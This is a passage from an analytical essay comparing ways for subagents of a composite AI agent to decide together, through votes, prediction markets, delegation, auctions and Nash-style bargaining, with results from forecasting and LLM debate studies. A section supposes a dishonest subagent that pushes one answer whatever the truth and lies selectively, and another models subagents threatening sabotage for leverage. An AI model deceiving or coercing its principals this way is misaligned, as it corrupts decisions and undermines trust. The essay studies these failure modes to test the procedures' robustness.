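A simple majority needs three right votes out of five. The two most accurate subagents are both right with probability 0.63, and the group then needs at least one right vote from the other three (probability 0.936). With probability 0.34 only one of the two is right, and the group needs two more right votes (0.648). With probability 0.03 both are wrong, and it needs all three (0.216). The total is

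$0.63 \times 0.936 + 0.34 \times 0.648 + 0.03 \times 0.216 = 0.816$

A market of traders with logarithmic utility gives the same answer as a vote with weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. It goes against the strongest subagent only when the other four all disagree with it. So the market is right if the strongest subagent is right and at least one other agrees, or if the strongest is wrong and the other four are all right:

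$0.9 \times (1 - 0.3 \times 0.4^3) + 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.6^3 = 0.898$

In the optimally weighted vote, the strongest subagent outweighs the other four together, so the group is right with probability 0.90. Delegating to the strongest subagent gives the same probability. An auction for control does too, if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each subagent bids what it expects to earn, because the strongest then bids 0.9 and wins.

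The answer becomes known whatever the group decides, so a decision market would work like an ordinary prediction market here. If the group had to choose the lower-priced answer 5% of the time, the market's accuracy would fall from 0.898 to 0.858.

The ranking changes if the five subagents are equally good. Suppose each is right with probability 0.7. A majority is then right with probability

$10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 + 5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.837$

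The market's decision matches the majority's because its price is the traders' average belief, which is above 0.5 exactly when at least three of the five favour yes. A delegate or auction winner decides no better than any of the others.

| Procedure | Accuracies 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | All five at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery with equal chances | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Simple majority | 0.816 | 0.837 |
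| Market with logarithmic utility | 0.898 | 0.837 |
| Delegation to the strongest, or auction for control | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Optimally weighted vote | 0.90 | 0.837 |

The optimally weighted vote does best in both groups, and the market comes very close without anyone having to measure accuracy.

Delegation also depends on knowing who is best. Suppose the first group picks the strongest subagent with probability $s$ and is otherwise equally likely to pick any of the other four, whose average accuracy is 0.625. Delegation then matches a simple majority when

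$0.9s + 0.625(1-s) = 0.816, \quad \text{so} \quad s \approx 0.70$

A group that is less than about 70% likely to identify its strongest member should therefore vote rather than delegate. A short track record may not be enough to reach that threshold. If the group picks whichever member has been right most often, breaking ties at random, it picks the strongest member 60% of the time after five questions and 78% of the time after ten. After five questions, the chosen delegate is right with probability 0.80, slightly below the majority's 0.816.

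Shared errors take away much of the advantage of voting. Suppose the five equal subagents have seen the same evidence on half of all questions, so they are all right or all wrong on those. The majority's accuracy then falls from 0.837 to 0.768, while a single delegate's stays at 0.70.

### Markets against polls

The largest experiments on human forecasters compare prediction markets with prediction polls. In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities and an algorithm combines them, so it is closer to a weighted vote than to an opinion poll. The experiments below come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015.

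*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls to forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls did better than markets when forecasters worked in teams and an algorithm combined their forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then correcting the result for bias. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

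Different people took part in the markets and the polls, so part of the difference could come from what they saw or how they approached the task. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) removed this problem in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* by having the same people do both. They assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events and asked each trader to state a probability before every order.

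The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors for yes and for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Using only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Also weighting people by past accuracy | 0.217 |
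| Also moving the result towards 0 or 1 | 0.210 |
| Market prices | 0.227 |
| Average of market prices and the final version of the beliefs | 0.210 |

A forecaster with the best record could get up to 10,000 times as much weight as one with the worst. The last adjustment turned an average of 70% into about 84%. One reason for this adjustment is that each forecaster ignores what the others know, which also made the market prices in the facts example too close to 0.5.

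The difference between 0.227 and 0.210 could be chance, so this experiment doesn't show whether prices or weighted beliefs did better. However, averaging the two was significantly better than using prices alone, so the traders knew things that the price did not fully reflect. They also sometimes traded against their own beliefs. 16% of their orders would have lost money on average if the beliefs they had just stated were correct. Dana and colleagues suggest that some of these traders were cautious and were paying to lock in a profit.

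*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) also compares larger crowds with small groups of top forecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2% of an earlier season. The table gives the Brier scores on 136 questions.

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Larger crowd (404 in the market, 430 in the poll) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Top forecasters (122 in the market, 139 in the poll) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

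The difference between markets and polls was again small enough to be chance. The difference between the top forecasters and the other crowd was too large to be chance, even though the groups of top forecasters were less than a third of the size. The comparison of markets with polls is weaker for the top forecasters, because many of them chose which one to use or stayed with the system they knew.

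These markets used an automated market maker. In an earlier season, Atanasov and colleagues had randomly assigned more than 1,300 people either to such a market or to one where traders could trade only with each other. Across 147 questions, forecasts were more accurate with the market maker (0.211 against 0.245), and exploratory analyses suggested that it helped most when few people were trading. This matters for a composite agent, which may have only a few traders.

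The experiments also give evidence about how well a group can identify its best members. Forecasters' ranks in one season had a correlation of 0.38 with their ranks in the next when they took part in polls, but only 0.20 when they traded in markets, where a single large bet can determine a trader's earnings. In a composite agent, wealth could likewise be a noisier measure of skill than a score for each forecast. Even so, the best traders did as well as newly promoted poll forecasters when both joined the same elite polls.

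None of these forecasters had a stake in any decision based on the forecasts. They competed for places on a leaderboard, and their gift cards did not depend on accuracy. The experiments can therefore show how well a procedure pools knowledge, but not how well it works when subagents want a particular answer.

### Voting and debate among language models

Researchers have also compared several decision procedures on groups of language-model instances, where they can change only the procedure. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, gave three instances of the same model different expert roles and had them discuss each question. Under the consensus procedures, the instances revised an answer in turn until enough of them agreed. Under the voting procedures, they discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on their separate answers.

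The experiment used two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and ran each test three times on 152 to 375 questions. The table shows average scores as percentages and leaves out approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision.

| Test | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
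| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that voting is better for reasoning, by 13.2 points on average, and consensus is better for knowledge, by 2.8 points. But two thirds of the advantage for reasoning comes from the murder mysteries, where the smaller model failed to follow the prompt under consensus. The larger model did follow it, and its average advantage from voting on the three reasoning tests is about 4 points, all from the other two tests. A single instance of the larger model, reasoning step by step, beat both the voting average and the consensus average on four of the six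 tests.

Approval voting failed because the instances approved nearly every answer. With the smaller model, 59% of the general-knowledge discussions ended without a decision. The instances also tended to polish the first proposal during discussion instead of offering their own. On the StrategyQA questions, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when each instance wrote its own answer first and then saw the others' solutions without discussing them.

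*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether debate adds anything to a vote. Five instances of one model answered questions from seven benchmarks, either voting at once or first revising their answers over two, three or five rounds of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single instance, 76.9% for an immediate majority vote and 73.8% for the best form of debate. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. A larger model, tested on two of the benchmarks, did about equally well with and without debate.

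Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of debate. Suppose each instance starts with a 0.6 chance of giving the right answer and becomes more likely to give the answers it hears from the others. On average, 60% of those answers are right, so its own chance of being right stays at 0.6. Debate introduces as many errors as it corrects. It also makes the answers more alike, so a final vote pools less independent information.

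Debate should help if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. When the experimenters prevented any instance from changing a right answer, the average rose to about 83%, but doing this requires already knowing which answers are right. Debate also slightly outperformed voting on medical questions when the instances had different professional roles.

Later studies suggest that the result depends on the model. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) finds that consensus generally beats voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters, while voting is clearly better for models with about 8 billion. These smaller models tend to accept the first or most common argument even when it is wrong. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), the early majority procedure gave the best overall results, though a single instance rivalled it on legal questions and multi-step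 reasoning. All these comparisons use models far weaker than today's best, so they are weak evidence of which procedure would suit a group of current models.

### Delegation against a majority vote

In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) compared a fixed dictator, a majority vote and delegation on 12,032 questions. They drew 128 answers to each question from one small model and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group counted as one voter, with its most common answer as its vote.

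Under delegation, a voter kept more of its vote when its eight answers agreed. It passed the rest to voters whose reasoning resembled its own, and they could pass it on too. The best dictator was right on 35.8% of questions, the majority on 40.7%, and delegation on 42.2%. At least one of the 16 voters had the right answer on only 44.7% of questions, so no method of choosing among their answers could have done better.

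All 16 voters came from the same model, so none was reliably better than the others. The dictator therefore did badly, for the same reason as the delegate in the group with equal accuracies. Delegation did better than majority voting because voters' confidence varied from question to question. Sakai and colleagues attribute the entire gain to how much of its vote each voter kept, and found that giving extra votes to apparently better voters did not help. This fits Strnad's case for letting uncertain voters leave part of their voting power unused, although here the voters passed that part to others.

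Copies of one model also make many of the same mistakes, so a large group of them may be little more accurate than one copy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that a market of 1,000 traders running on the same model is equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing different models under the same market rules substantially reduced the problem, so the rules were not its cause.

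Procedures are harder to compare when the forecasters differ too. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that an average of language models' forecasts has about twice the Brier score of a human prediction market. But the humans chose which questions to trade on and could react to one another, while the models could not see one another's estimates, so the result does not show how much of the difference comes from the market.

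### When the strongest subagent wants a particular answer

In nearly all these experiments, the participants' only reason to prefer an answer was that it was right. Strnad makes the same assumption in his analysis of voting, and defends it by arguing that a procedure that does badly even when everyone shares a goal is unlikely to be useful in harder conditions.

But doing well on this test guarantees little. In the facts example, suppose the strongest subagent now wants the group to say yes whatever the truth is. It always votes yes, chooses yes if it is the delegate, and bets as though it were 90% sure of yes. The others remain honest, and the group does not yet know about the change.

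| Procedure | All five want the right answer | The strongest always pushes for yes |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery with equal chances | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Simple majority | 0.816 | 0.684 |
| Market with logarithmic utility | 0.898 | 0.566 |
| Delegation to the strongest | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Optimally weighted vote | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Under simple majority, the group needs two right votes from the four honest subagents when the true answer is yes, and it gets them with probability 0.850. When the answer is no, it needs three and gets them with probability 0.518. The average is 0.684.

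The procedures that gain most from an expert also lose most when the expert is dishonest. Delegation and the optimally weighted vote fall from first place to last and do no better than a coin toss. The lottery loses least, because a subagent drawn a fifth of the time can spoil only a fifth of the decisions. It is also strategyproof with any number of options, so it still has some use despite its poor result in the generous test.

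Over many questions, the market can recover. If all five subagents started with equal money, the dishonest one loses more than two thirds of its money the first time the answer turns out to be no. Once it has lost nearly everything, the other four can reach an accuracy of 0.72 if their money is still about equal. A group that votes could also recover by keeping scores and updating its voting weights. Neither remedy works well against a subagent that is honest on most questions and lies only on the few it cares about most, because its good record gives it the influence to win those.

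Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment comes closest to testing such a conflict among human traders. It pushed prices up or down at random, but it tested only markets. For voting, *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) proposes a benchmark that gives a language model its own preferences and enough information to reason about an election. A program checks every ballot the model could cast to see whether a false one would get it a better result. The benchmark can compare how easily a model manipulates different voting rules, but it covers only one manipulating voter at a time. Several subagents of a composite agent could manipulate together, make deals, and remember who broke them.

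The table below compares the main procedures for disputes about both facts and values.

| Procedure | When truth-telling is best | What accuracy depends on | How it treats minorities | What it needs in order to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority or plurality vote | Always with two options, if "truth" means the result a subagent wants; not reliably with more | How many subagents vote, how accurate they are and how independent their errors are | The same majority can outvote them every time | An agreed list of voters and options |
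| Optimally weighted vote | When subagents share a goal | Correct weights and independent errors | Influence follows accuracy, not agreed shares | A reliable measure of each subagent's accuracy |
| Random dictatorship | Always | The average accuracy of the subagents, weighted by their chances | Each decides in proportion to its weight | A fair draw whose result everyone accepts |
| Lottery with conditional approval (MaxParC) | Not always, since the best ballot depends on the others' | It looks for compromise and does not pool evidence well | A faction that refuses a compromise keeps its share of the lottery | Ratings of every option and a fair draw |
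| Domain delegation | When an owner's preferences do not depend on choices in other domains | The accuracy of each domain's owner | Full control within their own domains and none elsewhere | Clear borders and a way to enforce deals across them |
| Delegation to an expert | When the expert's goals match the group's | The expert's accuracy and the group's chance of picking the right expert | Only the limits on the delegate protect them | A track record, limits on the delegate and a promise not to overrule it |
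| Prediction market | When traders care only about money and cannot gain by moving prices or misleading one another | What traders know, who has the money and how independent their errors are | Influence follows wealth, so subagents that predict badly lose it | Questions with answers that come out, and a currency that subagents value |
| Decision market | As in a prediction market, if every action also has some chance and payments are scaled to match | The same, and whether prices reflect what actions would cause | A separate agreement on goals decides how much their interests count | Some random choices, large payments and an agreed measure of success |
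| Auction for control | When the winner pays the second-highest bid and learns nothing about its own reward from rival bids | The accuracy of the winning bidder | They can outbid others on what matters most to them while their money lasts | A currency and an agreed measure of reward |

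## Bargaining over which procedure to adopt

Subagents can bargain over a procedure much as they would over a single decision. A subagent can value each procedure by estimating what it would get under it from each kind of decision it expects, then taking the average. It does not need to foresee the particular decisions.

Suppose subagents A and B have weights of 60% and 40% and disagree about every decision. Half of the decisions are worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and the other half are worth 1 to A and 3 to B. The subagent that gets its way receives what the decision is worth to it, and the other receives 0. The table shows the average payoff per decision.

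| Procedure | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Domains (each decides what it cares about most) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Domains produce the largest total because every decision goes to the subagent that cares more about it. But A would prefer majority voting, so the totals don't show what the two would agree on.

The subagents' forecasts also affect the bargaining. If each subagent expects 60% of future decisions to be the kind it cares about most, each expects 1.8 from domains. They can't both be right, but their optimism makes domains easier to agree on.

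### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict or recommend an agreement between two parties who know what each would get from it. The answer depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the talks fail. If the fallback gives A and B utilities of $d_A$ and $d_B$, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

$(u_A - d_A) \times (u_B - d_B)$

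among those that leave neither party worse off than the fallback. Kaczmarek and colleagues list the four axioms from which Nash derived it:

1. Scale invariance: measuring a party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the agreement.
2. Pareto optimality: no other possible agreement is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
3. Symmetry: if the parties are in identical positions, they get the same.
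4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

The proof that these axioms lead to a product starts by rescaling both utilities so that the fallback is worth 0 to each party and the agreement with the highest product is worth 1 to each. The parties can agree on lotteries, so the set of possible payoffs is convex. No pair of payoffs in it can then add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would raise the product. The proof then enlarges the set to include every pair that adds up to 2 or less. This larger set is symmetrical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require its solution to be (1, 1). By the independence axiom, removing the added pairs doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

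For a given total, the product is larger when the gains are divided more evenly. If one agreement gives both parties a gain of 4 and another gives them 2 and 6, the first has the larger product, 16 compared with 12. Because of scale invariance, a party also gets nothing extra by multiplying all its utilities by a thousand, which protects the others from fanaticism.

Nash's axioms describe a good agreement but not how the parties would reach it. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) cites a later result showing that if two parties take turns making offers, and the talks may break down after each round, rational play leads to Nash's solution.

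### Why the fallback matters

The table shows what A and B would gain or lose by adopting domains, depending on the fallback.

| Fallback | Payoffs under the fallback | A's gain from domains | B's gain from domains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint decisions | 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Both accept |
| Random dictatorship | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Both accept |
| Weighted majority | 2, 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | A refuses |

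With a fallback of (0, 0), the Nash product is 2.25 for domains, 0.96 for random dictatorship and 0 for majority voting, so domains are the Nash solution. They are also the solution when random dictatorship is the fallback. Mixing several procedures would not give a higher Nash product in either case.

If majority voting is the fallback, A already wins every decision, so B has nothing to offer. If the subagents had a currency that both valued equally, they could instead adopt domains and have B pay A 1 per decision, which would leave A with 2.5 and B with 0.5.

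A's weight also matters when the fallback is random dictatorship. With weight $w$, A expects $2w$ from the fallback, so it accepts plain domains only if $w$ is below 75%. With 80% of the weight, A would also demand some of B's questions.

Before subagents join together, the fallback is usually that each goes its own way. After they join, the fallback is more likely to be the procedure they already use. If a group adopts majority voting temporarily, its largest member may therefore block every alternative. Random dictatorship is a safer temporary choice because, in this example, both subagents could gain from replacing it with a better procedure.

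In a larger group, repeated bargaining can make the original fallback less important. Fain and colleagues study a procedure in which two randomly chosen members bargain, and their agreement becomes the fallback for the next pair. The options lie on a line, a tree or a grid, and a member's disutility from an option is its distance from their favourite. Each pair's Nash solution is then the median of their two favourites and the fallback. For example, if two members favour points 2 and 9 on a line and the fallback is 12, they agree on 9. If the fallback is 5, they keep it, because any move would make one of them worse off.

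The process's expected distortion falls below 1.22 within nine rounds, wherever it starts. No rule that always picks some member's favourite can guarantee a distortion below 2 in this setting. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium. But the process relies on having many members, so that later pairs can move away from an outcome that suits only a few. When just A and B bargain, with majority voting as the starting point, A refuses every time.

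### Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have studied the choice of fallback most closely for a person torn between moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a bargain and leave out voting. They use a weighted version of Nash's solution, which Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, writes as the choice that maximises

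$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)^{w_i}$

where $w_i$ is the person's credence in theory $i$.

According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three fallbacks: random dictatorship, whatever would happen if the person did nothing, and an "anti-utopia" in which every theory gets its worst result from the available options. If the anti-utopia is the fallback, even an option that nobody would choose can affect the agreement by making the fallback worse for one theory.

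With random dictatorship as the fallback, a larger theory benefits from its weight twice, in the lottery and in the exponents. If A and B bargained this way, A would get 1.52 and B 1.44. A would decide all the questions it cares about most and 4% of the others. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead count credence only once. Each theory starts with its share of the person's money, or of the chances in a lottery, and they then bargain as equals.

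Their version gives a sensible answer to the case of the flooding mineshafts. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both theories, blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on the first and 5 on the second, and leaving both open scores 16 and 8. If there is no agreement, a coin toss decides which shaft to block, with expected scores of 15 and 7.5. Leaving both shafts open scores higher than the coin toss on both theories, and it is the Nash solution.

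Bargaining cannot produce a compromise when there are only two options and the theories disagree about them. Greaves gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Any change from the lottery makes one theory worse off, so the model recommends eating meat with probability 90%, however serious the possible wrong is.

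Stakes start to matter when the theories bargain over several decisions at once. In Greaves's example, someone torn equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to local people in need or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. The table gives the value of each combination under utilitarianism, then under common-sense morality.

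| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to local people in need | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, both choices end in a coin toss, and each theory's expected payoff is 0. If they bargain over both together, they agree to let two die and to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each. Common-sense morality gets its preferred option on killing, and utilitarianism gets its preferred option on charity. Similarly, A and B can do no better than the lottery's 1.2 and 0.8 if they bargain over one decision at a time, but each can get 1.5 if they bargain over the whole series.

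The recommendation depends on how one groups the decisions, and any grouping short of a plan for the person's whole life seems arbitrary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the theories should bargain over whatever plans the person can decide on now. Most people can consider a killing and a donation together, so the theories would bargain over both at once.

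This reply suits composite agents well, because subagents can decide on a procedure now. Bargaining over procedures therefore lets them trade across far more decisions than they could list.

Greaves also points out that the model nearly breaks down if the person gives any credence to a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. That theory's gain is always 0, so the product is 0 whatever the person does. A composite agent could presumably leave an indifferent subagent out of the bargaining, since it would have no reason to object.

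The main alternative to bargaining is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the action with the highest average score across the theories, weighted by credence. In the working paper *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2023), Cotton-Barratt and Greaves found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism but tentatively judged it inferior overall. The published version leaves open whether bargaining is better than a form of averaging that puts the theories on a common scale by comparing the structure of their scores.

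### Random dictatorship as a bargaining principle

Random dictatorship can serve as a test of fairness even for a group that would never use it to make decisions. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* builds on the economist Roger Myerson's work from 1983 and 1984. Under conditional random dictatorship, each party has an equal chance of dictating the agreement, provided the others get at least what they would have without an agreement.

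In Salamanca's example, an object is worth $0 to its seller and $10 to the only buyer. The seller would set the price at $10 if allowed to dictate it, and the buyer would set it at $0. The average of these prices is $5, which splits the gains evenly.

But the lottery can be wasteful. Suppose the seller must pay a tax of 60% on anything above $5. The seller keeps $7 from a price of $10, so the lottery gives the seller $3.50 and the buyer $5 on average. Trading at $5 for certain is better for the seller and just as good for the buyer. Salamanca solves this with Nash's independence axiom. Without the tax, the lottery would give each party $5 on average. The tax removes some possible agreements but still allows $5 each, so that should still be the solution.

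The same reasoning leads A and B to domains when their fallback is (0, 0). If each had an equal chance of dictating, the dictator would take every decision for itself, and each subagent would expect 1. If they could also divide a total of 3 in any way they liked, the dictator would take all 3, and each would expect 1.5. Domains give each of them 1.5 using only the options they actually have.

Myerson's larger concern was bargaining between parties with private information. Suppose the seller knows whether an object is good or poor. A good one is worth $5 to the seller and $10 to the buyer, and a poor one is worth $0 to the seller and $5 to the buyer. The buyer thinks there is a 40% chance that the object is good, so without knowing its quality, the buyer will pay up to $7 (0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $5).

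A seller could demand $7 whether the object is good or poor. But a seller with a good object prefers a plan in which the buyer pays $5 for an object the seller describes as poor and $10 for one described as good, with a sale at $10 going through only half of the time. A seller with a poor object expects $5 whether it lies or not, so it has no reason to lie. A seller with a good object gains $2.50 on average under this plan, compared with $2 from the flat price.

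A seller with a poor object would prefer the $7 price, but if the seller insists on it, the buyer can infer that the object is poor and refuse to pay more than $5. Myerson therefore argued that both kinds of seller should demand the plan with two prices. Under this plan, half of the possible sales of good objects fail, a loss needed to keep sellers honest about quality. Subagents that cannot see each other's utilities may likewise have to accept some waste in any procedure they agree on.

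### Threats and extreme opening positions

A subagent can also improve its result by changing the fallback. In the values example, with the lottery as the fallback, the Nash solution is the compromise K. But suppose C announces before the talks that it will vote for R whatever happens, and A and B believe it. Their best option is still to make a deal without C, which leaves C better off than if it had joined them. C keeps this advantage because no further agreement could help one subagent without hurting another. However, A and B could make similar commitments, and if all three do, the result is the lottery again.

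Subgroups can also threaten to break away, and Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's axioms to these cases. They conclude that the parties should subtract the ordinary fallback from each payoff before multiplying, but should treat a subgroup's threat only as a limit on which agreements are possible. In the values example, A and B can get 0.525 each from a deal without C, so they would reject any agreement that gave both of them less. K gives them more than that, so their threat does not affect the outcome.

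A threat to cause harm can have a much larger effect. Suppose B can commit to sabotage if talks fail, which would leave A with −10 and B with 0. Domains would then give A a gain of 11.5 and B a gain of 1.5, for a product of 17.25. If B instead decided everything, A would gain 10 and B would gain 2, for a product of 20. The Nash solution therefore gives B every decision, even though B never has to carry out the threat.

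Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects to the reasoning behind such concessions. It may make sense to concede a lot to someone who will otherwise harm you through no choice of their own, but it doesn't follow that you should concede to someone who could choose not to harm you. A subagent that concedes in both cases gives the others a reason to find new ways of hurting it.

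Refusing every unequal deal is risky too, because honest parties can disagree about what is fair. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose two parties must divide $100, and one thinks an even split is fair but is offered $40. It can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $60 = $50, so it does no better than if it had offered an even split, and most deals still go through.

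*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, shows how parties can limit the damage when talks fail, without agreeing in advance on what is fair. If each chooses the strategy that is best given its own beliefs, then under certain conditions they avoid any outcome that is worse for everyone than every efficient one. This doesn't settle who gets what. Two countries, for example, might still fail to agree on a border, but they would not destroy each other over it.

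The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) solution goes further and is meant to remove the reward for making threats. This is easiest to see in an example where B can choose among three actions and A can only pay.

| B's action | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Do what B likes best | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Sabotage | −20 | 4 | −16 |

If the fallback is sabotage and the parties split the gains from cooperating evenly, each gains 14. A ends up with −6 and B with 18, so A has to pay B 16. If sabotage were worth −200 to A, B would end up with 108.

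Under ROSE, A pays B 3, which is just enough to make cooperation as good for B as its favourite action. A ends up with 7 and B with 5. Making the sabotage more harmful would not change B's payoff, because B does not want to carry it out for its own sake. In one-sided cases like this, ROSE is the only solution that is efficient, gives each party at least what it can guarantee alone, ignores duplicate actions, never penalises B for having more actions, and ignores B's ability to destroy value without lowering its own payoff.

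When both parties can act, ROSE averages over who goes first. The first party chooses its action and pays the second just enough to cooperate. The second party then claims any remaining gains.

For A and B, who cannot pay each other, ROSE starts from the most that each could demand without pushing the other below the fallback. With a fallback of (0, 0), this maximum is 2 for each. Agreeing to use domains gives each 0.5 less than the maximum, which makes domains a ROSE solution. Threatening sabotage doesn't help B here, because B still cannot get more than 2.

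However, ROSE also allows two other agreements in this case, one worth 1.67 to A and 1 to B and one with these payoffs reversed. The subagents' shortfalls in these two are unequal, but they match after adjusting for the rate at which the subagents can trade utility. A and B would still have to bargain over which of the three agreements to adopt. All three are at least as good for both of them as tossing a coin to decide who is in charge.

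ROSE does not protect B if majority voting is the fallback, because A can then refuse anything worth less than 2 to it. A party can also still gain from some threats, by making all of the other party's options bad except the one it wants. Its gain depends on how much it wants that option, not on how much harm it could do. The proposal lacks a proof that a ROSE solution always exists when the parties cannot pay each other.

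### Betting influence on forecasts

So far A and B have disagreed only about what they want. When parties also disagree about the facts, an efficient agreement lets them bet on who is right, as with the cake whose colour was unknown. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how such bets should change each party's influence. If A and B have weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and gave what happened probabilities of $p_A$ and $p_B$, A's new weight is

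$w_A' = \frac{w_Ap_A}{w_Ap_A + w_Bp_B}$

Suppose A and B each start with a weight of 1/2, and A gives an event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.4. If the event happens, A's weight rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3 and B's falls to 1/3. If it doesn't happen, A's weight falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4 and B's rises to 3/4.

Both parties welcome this in advance because each expects to gain influence from the other. A's own forecast gives it an expected weight of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.58, and B's gives B an expected weight of 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.58.

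In his proof, Critch imagines a weighted coin that has already landed but that nobody can see. If it landed on A's side, the world works as A believes and A's utilities are the right ones to pursue, and likewise for B. An efficient agent acts as though it were uncertain which side the coin landed on. Whenever it observes something A predicted better than B did, it becomes more confident that the coin landed on A's side, and so gives more weight to what A wants. Critch suggests that a human mind that worked roughly like this might experience such a shift as discovering the answer to a moral question.

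Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it in a simple environment. But the theorem describes only what an efficient agreement looks like, and many efficient agreements are ones nobody would expect both parties to accept. For example, an agent that ignores B completely is efficient. Critch notes that the theorem doesn't account for the fallback, and that a party might exaggerate how good its fallback is to get a larger starting weight.

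The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B has seen something A has not, A would want to learn from B and might give up some influence in exchange. Critch leaves this kind of trade to future work, along with the problem of getting parties to report their beliefs and utilities honestly.

### Would bargaining lead to markets, auctions and votes?

Ngo hypothesizes that subagents bargaining under ideal conditions would often agree to use prediction markets for forecasts, auctions for plans and votes for values. Ngo cites Critch's result as support for the claim about prediction markets, and Critch's formula for updating weights is indeed the same as the formula for updating traders' shares of money in a market of Kelly bettors.

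However, the match also makes it harder to keep the three parts separate. In an efficient agreement, subagents in effect bet on their forecasts, and those that forecast well gain influence over the group's goals. If votes on values had fixed weights, the subagents would lose the benefit of these bets, as Alice and Bob do if their robot always splits the cake. Subagents would therefore need to be able to buy votes with their market winnings. Critch's result involves no trading and assumes that everyone's beliefs are known, so it doesn't show that strategic subagents would choose a market.

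The evidence for voting on values is weaker. Ngo favours it because values lack feedback, but that rules out only prediction markets, not other procedures. In the example of A and B, the best agreement gives each subagent its own domain, and plain majority voting is the worst of the three for B. Ngo has in mind the lottery over ballots that Newberry and Ord propose, which would do better than majority voting. Under the lottery, A could vote B's way on the questions B cares about most if B did the same for A, and each would then get 1.5, the same as when each has its own domain.

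An auction could lead to the same result. If A and B had equal budgets and bid for the right to decide each question, each would probably win the questions it cared about most. The Nash solution depends only on payoffs, so it ranks domains, a lottery with vote trading and an auction equally when all three give both subagents 1.5. The choice between them would have to depend on something else, such as how hard each is to run or how well each works when subagents lie.

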